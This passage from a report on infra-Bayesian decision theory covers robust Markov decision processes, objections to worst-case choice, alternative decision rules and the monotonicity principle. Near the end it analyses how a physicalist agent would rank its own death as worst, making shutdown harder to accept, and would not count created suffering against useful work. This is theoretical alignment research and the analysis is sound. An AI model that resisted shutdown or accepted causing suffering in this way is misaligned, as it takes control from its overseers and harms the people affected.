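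The number of corner points can grow too. Updating adds none, but a weighted mixture combines one corner from each hypothesis in every possible way, so ten hypotheses with two corners each can produce 1,024 combinations. *CREPO* (2021), a collection of test problems for credal networks, describes a similar difficulty. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities, and a credal network replaces those probabilities with credal sets. Working only with the corners of these sets may not prevent exponential growth, and inference is hard even on simple graphs where it is easy for an ordinary Bayesian network.

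Planning can be hard even when the hypothesis is a single environment rather than a set. If some of the environment's state is hidden, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if the agent knows exactly how the environment works. Kosoy has also pointed out that even Bayesian theory has efficient algorithms with guarantees only for limited hypothesis classes, such as environments with a small number of states.

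The efficient learner for robust linear bandits shows that computing with laws is sometimes tractable, though small changes to its setting make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient only if its regret over T rounds is below T raised to a fixed power less than 1. If regret only had to become negligible eventually, an exponentially slow learner could qualify by delaying each calculation until enough rounds had passed for its running time to be polynomial in the number of rounds. A proof that a class is learnable is therefore very weak evidence that a computer could learn it in practice.

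Restricting Murphy can also save computation. Kosoy and Pathak discuss work on smoothed adversaries, which can't concentrate too much probability on any small set of outcomes. The distributions such an adversary may choose form a credal set, and an agent with a fast solver for a related optimisation problem can then learn efficiently. But that agent knows the credal set in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner has to find it.

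### Robust Markov decision processes

Researchers have used robust Markov decision processes to compute worst-case policies for problems with states since the mid-2000s. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, which together with the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. The robust version allows a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected reward. In infra-Bayesian terms, the agent already knows the law and only has to plan.

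Planning is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which cites a 2013 result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Most work therefore assumes rectangular sets, in which Murphy chooses the probabilities for each state separately. This resembles the condition that Epstein and Schneider used to make planning consistent with updating. Rectangularity allows efficient computation with modified versions of the classical algorithms, as Grand-Clément explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

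In the simplest case, Murphy also chooses separately for each action. The guaranteed discounted total v(s) from state s then satisfies

v(s) = max over a, min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[r + γ v(s′)],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set for that state and action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The algorithm starts with a guess for v, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it to less than 1% of its original size.

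For example, suppose an operator can run a machine fast or slowly. A broken machine earns nothing and has a 1/2 chance of working again on the next turn. The table gives the discounted average reward for γ = 0.9, starting with a working machine.

| Speed | Reward while working | Chance of breaking each turn | Worst-case average | Average at the interval's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
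| Slow | 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The robust policy runs the machine slowly, while an operator who relied on the midpoints would run it fast.

Rectangular sets can misrepresent what the modeller knows. If a hot room makes breakdowns more likely at both speeds, this model still lets Murphy choose a hot room for one speed and a cool room for the other. A more general rectangular set can link actions within a state but not across states. With these sets, the best policy may have to randomise, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes. Murphy then has to choose before the agent draws its action, so randomising can protect the agent, as a private coin did in the game against Omega.

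Robust Markov decision processes have a much longer practical record than infra-Bayesian agents. The work cited in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) covers medical treatment, inventory control and radio power settings. A designer who can observe the state and write down reasonable intervals can use a robust Markov decision process to compute a cautious policy without infradistributions.

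Infra-Bayesian theory is meant for agents that don't know which law holds or that face predictors. Aryal and colleagues note that robust Markov decision processes usually assume the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy. In the robust decision processes of Appel and Kosoy, described in the section on learning, the model is of this rectangular kind, but the agent must also learn the law. Planning is easy once the law is known, so the unsolved problem is learning efficiently at the √T rate.

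### Who chooses the sets

In all these examples, a person decided what Murphy may do, and a small change in that decision can change the robust policy. If the highest chance of breaking at the fast speed were 0.27 instead of 0.3, the robust policy would run the machine fast.

Data can help set such limits. If the machine broke down in 20 of 100 turns at one speed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a breakdown is about 0.12 to 0.28. But this calculation assumes the chance stays the same, and an agent needs Knightian uncertainty most when an unknown mechanism can change that chance.

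An agent for general use would need a class of laws and a prior over them. Matolcsi, who reviewed the framework in 2023 after about three months of study, objected that it doesn't address the problems this creates. An agent that can handle many situations needs many hypotheses, which slows its learning, and a sufficiently general prior is uncomputable, like Solomonoff's. This criticism still applies in 2026 because no later result supplies a general-purpose class.

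### The difficulty of the texts

Few people have been able to work on these problems, partly because the original texts are so hard to read. Matolcsi reported in 2023 that, by Kosoy's count, only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence of posts. Much of the theory appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, includes a March 2022 job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory.

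A year later, Wentworth (2023) offered a prize in *$500 Bounty/Contest* for explaining infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Wentworth guessed that the theory describes a standard zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary, rederived in "unnecessarily-abstract language". Other people added $980 to the prize. No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked, but Matolcsi received 75% of the money for an explanation without mathematics.

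The complaint is partly right. Grand-Clément describes robust Markov decision processes as two-player games, and finds this useful for building intuition and constructing counterexamples. A zero-sum game also describes how an infra-Bayesian agent chooses a policy under a known law. But the game doesn't by itself explain how the agent can learn which laws are true, or why its beliefs need offsets after an update.

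Appel and Kosoy now recommend Gelb's newer series as an introduction instead of their 2020 sequence, because the sequence uses obsolete notation and they didn't write it for teaching. Fourteen participants in a mentored research programme and their mentor wrote the 2026 program, so the theory has become accessible enough for a larger group to use.

The difficulty of the texts leaves fewer people to check and extend the theory, though it doesn't make the theory wrong. In 2023, Matolcsi found very few proven results that distinguish infra-Bayesian agents from AIXI, a well-known ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction, and thought this unsurprising after a few years of work by two people. Matolcsi advised newcomers to try their own approach before studying this one. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 and the efficient learner of 2026, which came after that review, weaken the criticism that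 the framework has no concrete results.

### Does the ideal describe capable systems?

Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, suggested that infra-Bayesianism might prove computationally intractable but still help with concepts and proofs. Byrnes preferred to handle partial hypotheses with a method based on prediction markets, because it seemed closer to how the brain builds its model of the world. Kosoy replied that prediction markets only make forecasts, that it is unclear how to apply them to an agent that acts, and that there is no reason to think infra-Bayesianism is less tractable.

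Byrnes also suspected that any method that works by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses would reach its limit far below human ability. People form new concepts by searching for useful ideas, and they find some thoughts rewarding and others not. Byrnes argued that a machine would need a similar process, and that this process could develop dangerous goals of its own.

Kosoy agreed that such a process matters and was trying to formalise it, but denied assuming anything about how the algorithm works inside. An algorithm can meet the standard of low regret by any method. Q-learning, for instance, satisfies a Bayesian regret bound even though it learns the values of actions without storing a list of hypotheses. Kosoy claimed that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm satisfies such a bound for some natural prior, including algorithms that use deep neural networks, although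 nobody can yet describe the prior for those.

Matolcsi used chess to illustrate how to predict a real system's behaviour from an ideal. Finding perfect play in chess would take far too much computation, but one can prove that a perfect player never falls for scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate. One can then guess with some confidence that a grandmaster or a strong chess program won't either, which is easier than working it out from the grandmaster's brain or the program's neural network.

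But Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal for this to work, and compared them to Napoleon. Napoleon had goals, sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, and, like most people, sometimes prepared for the worst, but understanding how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would hardly have helped the British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expected advanced AI to be a similar patchwork of heuristics, though much stranger. Kosoy guesses that the theory will still give useful insights into real systems if we treat them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents.

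Kosoy's reply answers the objection that nobody would build an AI system that calculates with infradistributions, but it doesn't show that capable systems have low maximin regret. A Bayesian regret bound covers only ordinary environments. Some common algorithms clearly fail the infra-Bayesian standard. For example, value-based learners that keep exploring fail it in Newcomb's problem. Designers who want a system to meet that standard may therefore have to train it differently.

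## Judging whether worst-case choice is too pessimistic

Training a system to have low maximin regret makes sense only if the worst case is a good basis for choice. A reader of the 2020 introduction doubted this, noting that any of us might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but we don't plan our days around that possibility. The worst case can be far worse than the average, so an agent that considers only the worst case seems bound to neglect most of what matters. The reader added that an agent without the truth among its hypotheses may also lack the true worst case. It would then have the drawbacks of caution without the protection.

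### Harsanyi's objection

Economists debated worst-case choice decades earlier. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that a society is just if people would agree to its institutions without knowing their own place in it, and that people in that position would choose by maximin. Harsanyi (1975) replied with an example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death. Maximin therefore favours the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is, and for the same reason it rules out ever crossing a street.

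Harsanyi considered it extremely irrational to base behaviour entirely on an unlikely event, however small its probability. He granted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well.

Harsanyi's version of maximin compares worst outcomes, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent compares worst expected values. Let the Chicago job be worth 1, the New York job 0.6 and death 0. If the agent's credal set limits the chance of a crash to q, the Chicago job has an expected value of at least 1 − q, and the agent takes it whenever q is below 0.4. If q is one in a million, the agent takes the Chicago job, as a Bayesian would. The objection applies in full only if the agent has no limit on the chance of a crash, because q is then 1.

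*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) criticises the rule for not being cautious enough. When the probabilities are known, a maximin agent accepts even a severe risk if the gamble is favourable on average, because it is cautious only about unknown probabilities. A designer who wants an agent to avoid known dangers has to build that into the rewards.

### Weighing the meteor

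Kosoy responded to the stroke example by arguing that the agent has a prior over many laws and takes the worst case only within each one. One of these laws can limit the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can learn that this law holds and plan accordingly. In Kosoy's view, the agent then assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

Another reader asked about a meteor that might come through the ceiling at any time. Suppose the agent can work or say goodbye to its friends, with the following rewards.

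| | No meteor | Meteor strikes | Weights 0.99 and 0.01 | Unweighted union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 6 | 1 | 5.95 | 1 |

With weights, the agent works, and would do so until the weight of the meteor exceeded 0.8. With the union, it would say goodbye every day. A single law that caps the chance of a strike at q gives the same result as a weight of q, so the agent doesn't need an exact probability to keep working.

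If a strike made both actions worthless, the meteor would not affect the weighted choice, because it would lower both values by the same proportion. A meteor that made everything wonderful whatever the agent did would not affect the choice either. The law that allows anything to happen also has no effect on the choice if the agent can guarantee nothing under it.

Another worry was that the agent would destroy resources to keep Murphy from using them. One of the introduction's authors answered by comparing a law under which the world is ordinary with a second law under which the harm Murphy can do grows with the energy available. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 under the first law and 0 under the second, while burning the energy is worth 0.2 under both. An agent that weights the two laws burns the energy only if the second has a weight above 0.8. But the author conceded that the weights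 can matter a great deal. If each law leads to disaster unless the agent performs a particular sequence of actions, the agent performs the sequence with the highest weight, as AIXI would.

Kosoy's reply therefore answers the objection that fear must paralyse the agent, but not the objection that the true worst case may be missing. The law that allows anything includes that case but doesn't affect the agent's choice, so only a more specific law can protect the agent.

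### What to weigh and what to leave open

The meteor example shows that the agent's behaviour depends on which uncertainties have weights. One critic of imprecise probability objects to this dependence in general. A Bayesian can divide uncertainty into levels in any way, because averaging over all the levels gives the same single distribution. A maximin agent's choice changes with the division, so the division needs a justification.

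Aryal and colleagues reserve the unweighted union for cases where there is no basis for a prior. Strokes and plane crashes do not qualify, because medical and accident records put at least a rough upper limit on their probability, and leaving it entirely open would discard that evidence. Leaving something open is much easier to justify when another agent chooses it, especially one that can predict our agent and change its behaviour in response.

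Kosoy's scheme gives a more systematic answer. It puts weights on whole laws and leaves open whatever each law doesn't describe. If the class of laws is learnable, the weights need not be accurate, because the agent eventually gets what each true law guarantees, whatever that law's weight.

This defence fails for the meteor, because a strike is a trap and the agent learns little about such a rare event from days without one. It has to get its weight or its limit from other evidence, such as the record of past impacts. Without such evidence, the theory of learning doesn't determine whether the agent should work or say goodbye. With the union, the agent doesn't have to invent a number, but it gives up reward in safe worlds, as the cautious agent did in the lever experiment.

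The same critic argued that maximin is useless for anyone who wants to get by with much less knowledge, because every action then looks catastrophic and the agent can only pick the least catastrophic one. That is true of a single very broad set. In a weighted mixture, the hopeless laws don't affect the choice, and the agent acts on the laws under which it can still achieve something. Kosoy and Matolcsi could not settle whether a feasible class contains enough of these laws.

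### Whether a set can express both caution and belief

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described the concavity of the lower expectation as a way of making risk-averse decisions. A reader of the 2020 introduction pointed out that the agent's set then has to express both what the agent believes and how much risk it will bear. The two may conflict. Suppose the even bits of a sequence come from a fair coin, and the odd bits come from another agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse gambler might make a small bet that the next odd bit is 1. But if the set records only that the other agent is unpredictable, the gambler never bets on that agent's bits.

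Kosoy replied that an agent with a credal set, whose reward is the money it ends up with, should bet either everything or nothing. If the chance of a 1 is between 0.52 and 0.6, each dollar bet on a 1 at even odds gains at least 4 cents on average, so the agent bets all it has. If the chance is between 0.45 and 0.6, each dollar bet could lose up to 10 cents on average, so the agent bets nothing.

With more general infradistributions, an agent may bet only part of its money. In Kosoy's example, one a-measure puts a scale of 3 on outcome 0, and another puts a scale of 1 on outcome 1. If an agent has $0.50 and bets x on outcome 1, its worst-case value is the smaller of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x. This is highest at x = 0.25, where both are 0.75, so the agent bets half its money.

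The reader then asked what fact about the world the 3 could represent, since it seemed to have been chosen to produce the desired bet. Kosoy answered that a credal set represents the claim that the true distribution lies inside it, and guarantees a minimum reward if that claim is true, while a more general infradistribution guarantees a minimum that varies with the true distribution. A simpler answer from the discussion was that the agent could learn whether to bet. If it had several laws, some of which made the odd bits partly predictable, it would bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

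Hill (2018) discusses the same problem in economics in *Decision under Uncertainty*. If the chance of drawing black from Ellsberg's urn of unknown mixture can be anything from 0 to 1, a maximin agent would rather bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from Ellsberg's. A narrower set, such as 0.4 to 0.6, makes the agent less cautious. But the narrower set could reflect either a belief that the urn is roughly balanced or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and we can't tell which from the agent's choices.

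A theorem that Hill cites makes this precise. One agent is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever it accepts an uncertain option over a sure reward, the other does too. For two maximin agents with the same utility function, this holds exactly when the less averse agent's set of probabilities lies inside the more averse agent's set. A difference in taste for uncertainty therefore looks just like a difference in belief. This matters when tastes and beliefs should come from different people. In climate policy, for example, scientists are supposed to supply the facts and the public the values, but a set of probabilities that also reflects aversion to uncertainty would already contain some of the values.

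An infra-Bayesian can avoid much of the problem by treating a law strictly as a claim about the environment. The caution then comes only from the maximin rule. A designer who narrows the law's set to make the agent less cautious risks making the law false, which would make the guarantee worthless. This reading is enough for the learning theorems. But the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which Kosoy and Pathak cite in support of maximin, don't justify it, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from the agent's preferences. After an update, the offsets also make the agent's beliefs depend on its goals.

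### Other rules for choosing

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps belief and caution apart. The agent gives each distribution P a weight m(P) and values an option f at

Σ m(P) φ(E_P[f]).

The weights represent the agent's beliefs, and the increasing function φ represents its attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. If φ is a straight line, the agent is Bayesian. If φ flattens out at high values, bad distributions count for more than their weights.

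In the meteor example, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and φ(x) = −e^(−θx), a larger θ means more caution. The agent works if θ is below about 0.85 and says goodbye if it is above, although it gives the meteor a weight of 1% in both cases. As θ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the case of infinite aversion to ambiguity.

Economists have disputed whether the separation is real. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, used thought experiments like Ellsberg's to question the model's axioms and the interpretation that it achieves this separation. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied that the model handles these experiments easily. Denti and Pomatto (2022) gave the model new axioms and showed that an agent's preferences uniquely determine its parameters.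 The more serious difficulty for the agents that Appel and Kosoy have in mind is that the model needs a weight for every distribution, and these agents can't supply those weights.

Other rules need only the set. The table applies four of them to the unweighted union.

| Rule | Work | Say goodbye | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | Say goodbye |
| Hurwicz, with α = 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | Work |
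| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 1 | 4 | Work |
| Unanimity | better without a meteor | better with one | None |

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested valuing an option at α times its worst expected value plus 1 − α times its best. With this rule an agent can be cautious in some cases and hopeful in others, as people are. Hill notes that people tend to avoid the unknown urn when there are two possible colours but to prefer it when there are ten. If the unknown urn could contain any mix of colours and α is 0.8, a bet on one colour from it is worth 0.2. That is less than the 0.5 from a known urn with two equally common colours, but more than the 0.1 from one with ten.

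Kosoy showed that the Hurwicz rule reduces to maximin with a different set of distributions. The new set mixes each distribution in the original set with the one that is best for the option the Hurwicz rule selects, giving each original distribution a weight of α. In the meteor example with α = 0.5, the rule selects working, and the best distribution for working has no meteor. The chance of a meteor in the new set is therefore at most 0.5, and maximin gives the values 5 and 3.5, the same as in the table. Kosoy expects a similar reduction to work for a much wider family of rules.

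Under minimax regret, the agent compares each option with the best option for each distribution, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Working falls short by 1 if the meteor strikes, and saying goodbye falls short by 4 if it doesn't, so the agent works. Kosoy notes that this rule also reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the reward function. In this example, adding an offset of 9 to the rewards under the meteor distribution is enough. Working is then worth min(10, 0 + 9) = 9 and saying goodbye is worth min(6, 1 + 9) = 6, so maximin also picks working.

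The rule has its own drawback, because adding an option that the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent could also hide in a shelter, which is worth 0 without a meteor and 5 with one. With this option added, working falls short of the best option by up to 5, saying goodbye by up to 4 and hiding by up to 10, so the agent switches from working to saying goodbye.

An agent can also suspend judgment. Under the unanimity rule, which statisticians call maximality, it prefers one option to another only if every distribution in the set favours that option. If the chance of a meteor is known to be below 0.8, working is better under every distribution, so the agent works. Under the full union it has no preference. Hill observes that few people dispute the preferences this rule yields. People disagree about what the agent should do when it yields none. The agent might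 keep to the status quo, put off the decision or choose at random, but if it does so inconsistently, a series of such choices can add up to a certain loss. Some economists therefore use maximin to settle the cases that unanimity leaves open. A learning algorithm needs some rule for these cases because it has to act on every turn.

### Which rules allow learning

The puzzles about predictors don't favour assuming the worst case over assuming the best. Kosoy agreed that an agent could assume the best case and expect an infinite punishment whenever Omega mispredicts it, where the maximin agent expects an infinite reward. Like the maximin agent, it would then treat Omega as accurate and one-box.

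Kosoy uses maximin mainly because it guarantees a minimum reward when the law is true, which a best-case value can't do. Kosoy has also reported an unpublished theorem about series of increasingly demanding guarantees, each of which sets a minimum expected reward for every environment. Under mild conditions, there is a law for which choosing by maximin amounts to meeting the most demanding guarantee in the series that any policy can meet. On this view, maximin is a general way to state what a designer wants to be sure of, and the designer can make the demands as modest as they like.

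Kosoy has also asked which other rules would still allow an agent to learn. The analysis covers rules that are continuous functions assigning a number to each credal set of distributions over short stretches of the agent's history. Learnability means the same as before, except that the rule under study replaces the worst case as the measure of a policy's value.

| Rule | Are natural classes learnable? |
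|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes |
| Hurwicz, for any α | Yes |
| Any rule under which a larger set never has a lower value | Apparently yes |
| The worst case for one reward plus the worst case for another | Not in general |
| Maximin plus a rule of the third kind | Not in general |

For maximin and the Hurwicz rule, the natural classes include the communicating laws with finitely many states. Kosoy finds the rules in the third row uninteresting because they amount to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent. The agent in the fourth row fears a separate Murphy for each of two goals, such as food and safety, although there may be no single course of events that is worst for both.

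Whether any other continuous rule allows learning is an open problem. If none does, maximin would gain a new kind of justification, since the classical axioms for rational choice don't involve learning. But this result wouldn't rule out the Hurwicz rule, and the analysis doesn't cover rules that need weights, that depend on the other available options or that sometimes give no answer.

### Pessimism as protection against traps

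Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also designed an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward, but their purpose was to avoid disasters that the agent's designers can't specify in advance. The agent is a Bayesian with a countable list of world-models. On each turn it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then ignores their probabilities and chooses by the worst case among them.

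The threshold β controls how pessimistic the agent is. If the meteor has a probability of 1%, an agent with β = 0.95 considers only the model without a meteor, and works. With β = 0.995, it considers both models and says goodbye. Some control like this seems necessary, since Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett from 2003 in which an agent that always assumed the worst possible return did more harm than good.

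A pessimistic agent explores too little to learn much by itself, so this one has a mentor, who may be a person. When the value of the mentor's policy appears sufficiently higher than the agent's own worst-case value, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent defers to the mentor less and less often, and that its policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's. They also proved that, for any event in a wide class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make that event happen for the first time.

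This last result holds, roughly, because the list can include, for each event, a copy of the true model in which all reward stops once the event occurs. Until then, the copy and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the copy alone. If the copy starts with a probability of 0.001, there is at most a 1% chance that its probability ever falls below 0.00001 before the event. An agent with β above 0.99999 therefore almost certainly keeps the copy among the models it considers, and sees nothing to gain from causing the event.

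The argument requires the true model to be on the list. Cohen and Hutter point out that a list of all computable models would be large enough to make this assumption harmless, but no real agent could calculate with it. Infra-Bayesian theory has the opposite strengths. It allows for a truth that the agent can't describe, but its learning theorems apply only to environments without traps. An optimistic learner such as IUCB may try an unfamiliar action because it would earn a high reward under some plausible law, which Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids doing. Kosoy regards the two problems as largely independent and thinks it may be possible to merge the two approaches, since both use maximin.

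## What the worst-case rule implies for an agent's values

So far, this report has taken the agent's rewards as given. But the worst-case rule can also limit which values an agent can act on. The clearest example comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which the agent is part of the physical universe. Such an agent can act only as if no event had negative value. Kosoy and Appel, who developed the extension, call this the monotonicity principle.

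### An agent inside the universe

The agents in earlier sections describe the world through their own actions and observations. For such an agent, a complete hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and a rule that translates physical states into observations, such as the pixels of its camera. That rule is far more complicated than the laws. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. The towel turns every pixel black, which is a simple event in the agent's terms, so the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes when this happens. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of physics don't single out that camera.

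In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a hypothesis describes the universe without giving any observer a special place. It combines beliefs about the physical state of the universe with beliefs about the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code, and locates itself by working out whether the universe runs that code and on what inputs. Its values depend only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. An agent that cares about a person therefore cares whether the universe runs the computation that makes up that person's life, and values that computation equally in a brain or a simulation.

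### How the monotonicity principle follows

The derivation has four steps.

1. The universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a light is green with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.4, so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. There is no matching upper limit. A more detailed description of the same universe might reveal further effects of the program, so the probability can be anything from 0.6 to 1. In general, the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. As Kosoy told Filan, something below the level of quantum fields might encode many suffering humans.
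3. The agent judges by the worst case. If it would rather a program didn't run, the worst case is that the program runs somewhere already.
4. Running the program once more therefore doesn't lower the guaranteed value, and the agent has no reason to avoid it.

Suppose an agent values a particular happy life at 5 and a particular life of suffering at −10. The worst case in each row of the table is the lowest value possible if at least the programs in that row are running.

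| Programs known to be running | Value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Happy life | 5 | −5 |
| Suffering | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −5 | −5 |

The agent's choices depend only on the last column, where adding the life of suffering changes nothing. If the agent can create both lives or neither, it creates both, although it values creating both at −5 and creating neither at 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that, whatever its values, the agent behaves as if it had a reward function that never falls when more programs run.

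For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst outcome, which makes it harder to get the agent to accept being shut down. Extra copies of itself can never be bad for it. In the reward function Kosoy and Appel construct for this agent, only the best-off copy counts. An agent with wider concerns ranks the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and it never objects to creating a separate world, however terrible life there would be.

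Many people believe that some lives are so bad that it would be wrong to create them. An agent that obeys the monotonicity principle can't act on this belief. If simulating suffering minds were a by-product of useful work, the agent would count the work as a benefit and would not count the suffering against it.

### Matolcsi's argument without physicalism

In April 2023, Matolcsi argued on LessWrong that the problem isn't limited to physicalism. His argument adds two assumptions to ordinary infra-Bayesianism. The first is the ethical assumption that when a person's suffering is perfectly copied n times, the badness grows more slowly than n. Matolcsi asks whether running a simulation of torture on a computer that double-checks every step is twice as bad as running it on one that doesn't. If not, badness can't be proportional to the number of copies. The second assumption is that the agent's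 laws place no limit on what happens in places it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks.

Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years. In the worst case, the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, so one more adds almost nothing. They contain no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good, so the ice cream keeps its full value and the agent accepts the deal.

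For example, suppose n copies are √n times as bad as one, and a single torture is a million times as bad as the ice cream is good. The next copy then adds badness equal to about 1,000,000/(2√n) times the value of the ice cream, which is less than the ice cream is worth once there are more than 250 billion copies. A Bayesian with the same ethics has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams, and refuses.

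Counting every copy in full would block the argument, because each further torture would be as bad as the first. But this view is hard to combine with physicalism, which has no notion of how many copies of a computation exist. Kosoy defended this feature by arguing that a computer with thicker wires doesn't contain more copies of the program it runs, an example much like Matolcsi's.

Kosoy replied to Matolcsi that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory does allow this, because it seemed the natural way to handle more detailed descriptions of the same universe. Outside physicalism, the assumption is easier to drop. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a law that rules out hidden copies, and the rest to a law that allows them. Under the first law, the deal loses a million times as much value as it gains,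 so the agent refuses as long as w is above one in a million. Matolcsi's argument therefore works against an agent only if nearly all of its prior weight is on laws that allow hidden suffering.

### How serious the objection is

About a year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to it was the apparent conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences. Every solution Kosoy knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

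Kosoy and Appel had considered several responses. The one they found most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, since people took centuries to stop treating the mind as metaphysically special. Another is that nobody can be sure death is the end. An agent that gives some probability to an afterlife can rank death above the worst outcome, so a preference for death over great suffering might reflect a belief about what follows death. A third is to accept the principle. Kosoy later added that we may be confused in thinking that hell is worse than death. If only the best-off future copy of a person matters, we could imagine that a "dead copy" always exists, and that the person's experience continues in that copy when something worse than death happens.

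These responses explain why human preferences might differ from a physicalist's, or suggest that we revise our preferences. They don't help a designer who wants an AI system to avoid creating suffering because its users think that creating it is wrong.

Kosoy and Appel also considered how much harm the principle would do in practice. They imagined an AI system that learns its user's reward function and then acts on the version of it that never decreases when more programs run. They argued that the results would be close to what the user wants in all probable scenarios. The system would choose wrongly between the end of everything and a worse future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to. They added that they could easily have overlooked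 other failures.

Kosoy has also suggested that the universe can run only finitely many computations. If so, an agent that values happy lives would avoid suffering, because suffering uses up resources that could have supported happiness. Matolcsi strongly rejects this argument as a basis for building powerful AI. The argument fails where suffering is a means to something good, as in the ice cream deal, because refusing the deal wouldn't free resources for a better use. Kosoy answered that the theory only points to directions for research, and that nobody is close to being confident enough in such assumptions to build a powerful autonomous system on them.

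### A version without the principle

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren (2025) presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. In the original version, the agent allows for every program that might be running. In the new one, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the agent's hypothesis gives a reason it must be. The program connected to the light now runs with probability exactly 0.6. In the example of the two lives, if the agent has no reason to think that either program is running, creating neither is worth 0 and creating both is worth −5, so it creates neither.

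Ogren starts with the original set of possibilities and keeps only those in which as little computation as possible is running. The resulting set then needs some repair to satisfy the consistency condition that an agent can't be sure of a computation's result unless the universe runs that computation. An agent can't know that 7 × 9 = 63 if nothing in the universe has ever worked it out or depended on it. But an agent can still know roughly what a computation would give, so it can judge that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating it in enough detail to make it happen.

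The new version also gives designers more choice about what an agent with several copies values, since the agent no longer has to care only about the best-off copy. But it has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw in 2021, when they mentioned a similar change as a "cheap" escape from monotonicity. They expected that change to damage the agent's ability to learn, because more specific hypotheses would no longer always lead to more specific conclusions.

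Ogren gives an example with one program, whose output is 1 or 2, and a physical universe with only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it adopts the more specific hypothesis that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, since it couldn't otherwise know the output. The more specific hypothesis therefore allows a possibility that the vaguer one excluded, which can't happen in the original theory.

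Nobody knows how much this matters for learning, because physicalist agents don't yet have a theory of learning, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining gap. Such a theory would need a definition of regret for these agents and proofs that they can keep it low. Kosoy expects part of the old difficulty to return at that stage. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, which limits what anyone can guarantee about preventing suffering. An agent that fears causing suffering by simulating minds may also avoid simulations it needs in order to learn. Ogren suggests that it might have to ignore what happens on one trusted computer.

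### When the agent doesn't know the goal

The agents above know what they value, but an AI system that serves people may not know what those people want. A designer could extend the worst case to cover this uncertainty too. In May 2023, Roger Dearnaley asked on LessWrong whether such a system would research people's preferences. It might consider this pointless if it assumed that Murphy always makes the true preferences the worst ones for it, because learning more could then improve only the best case.

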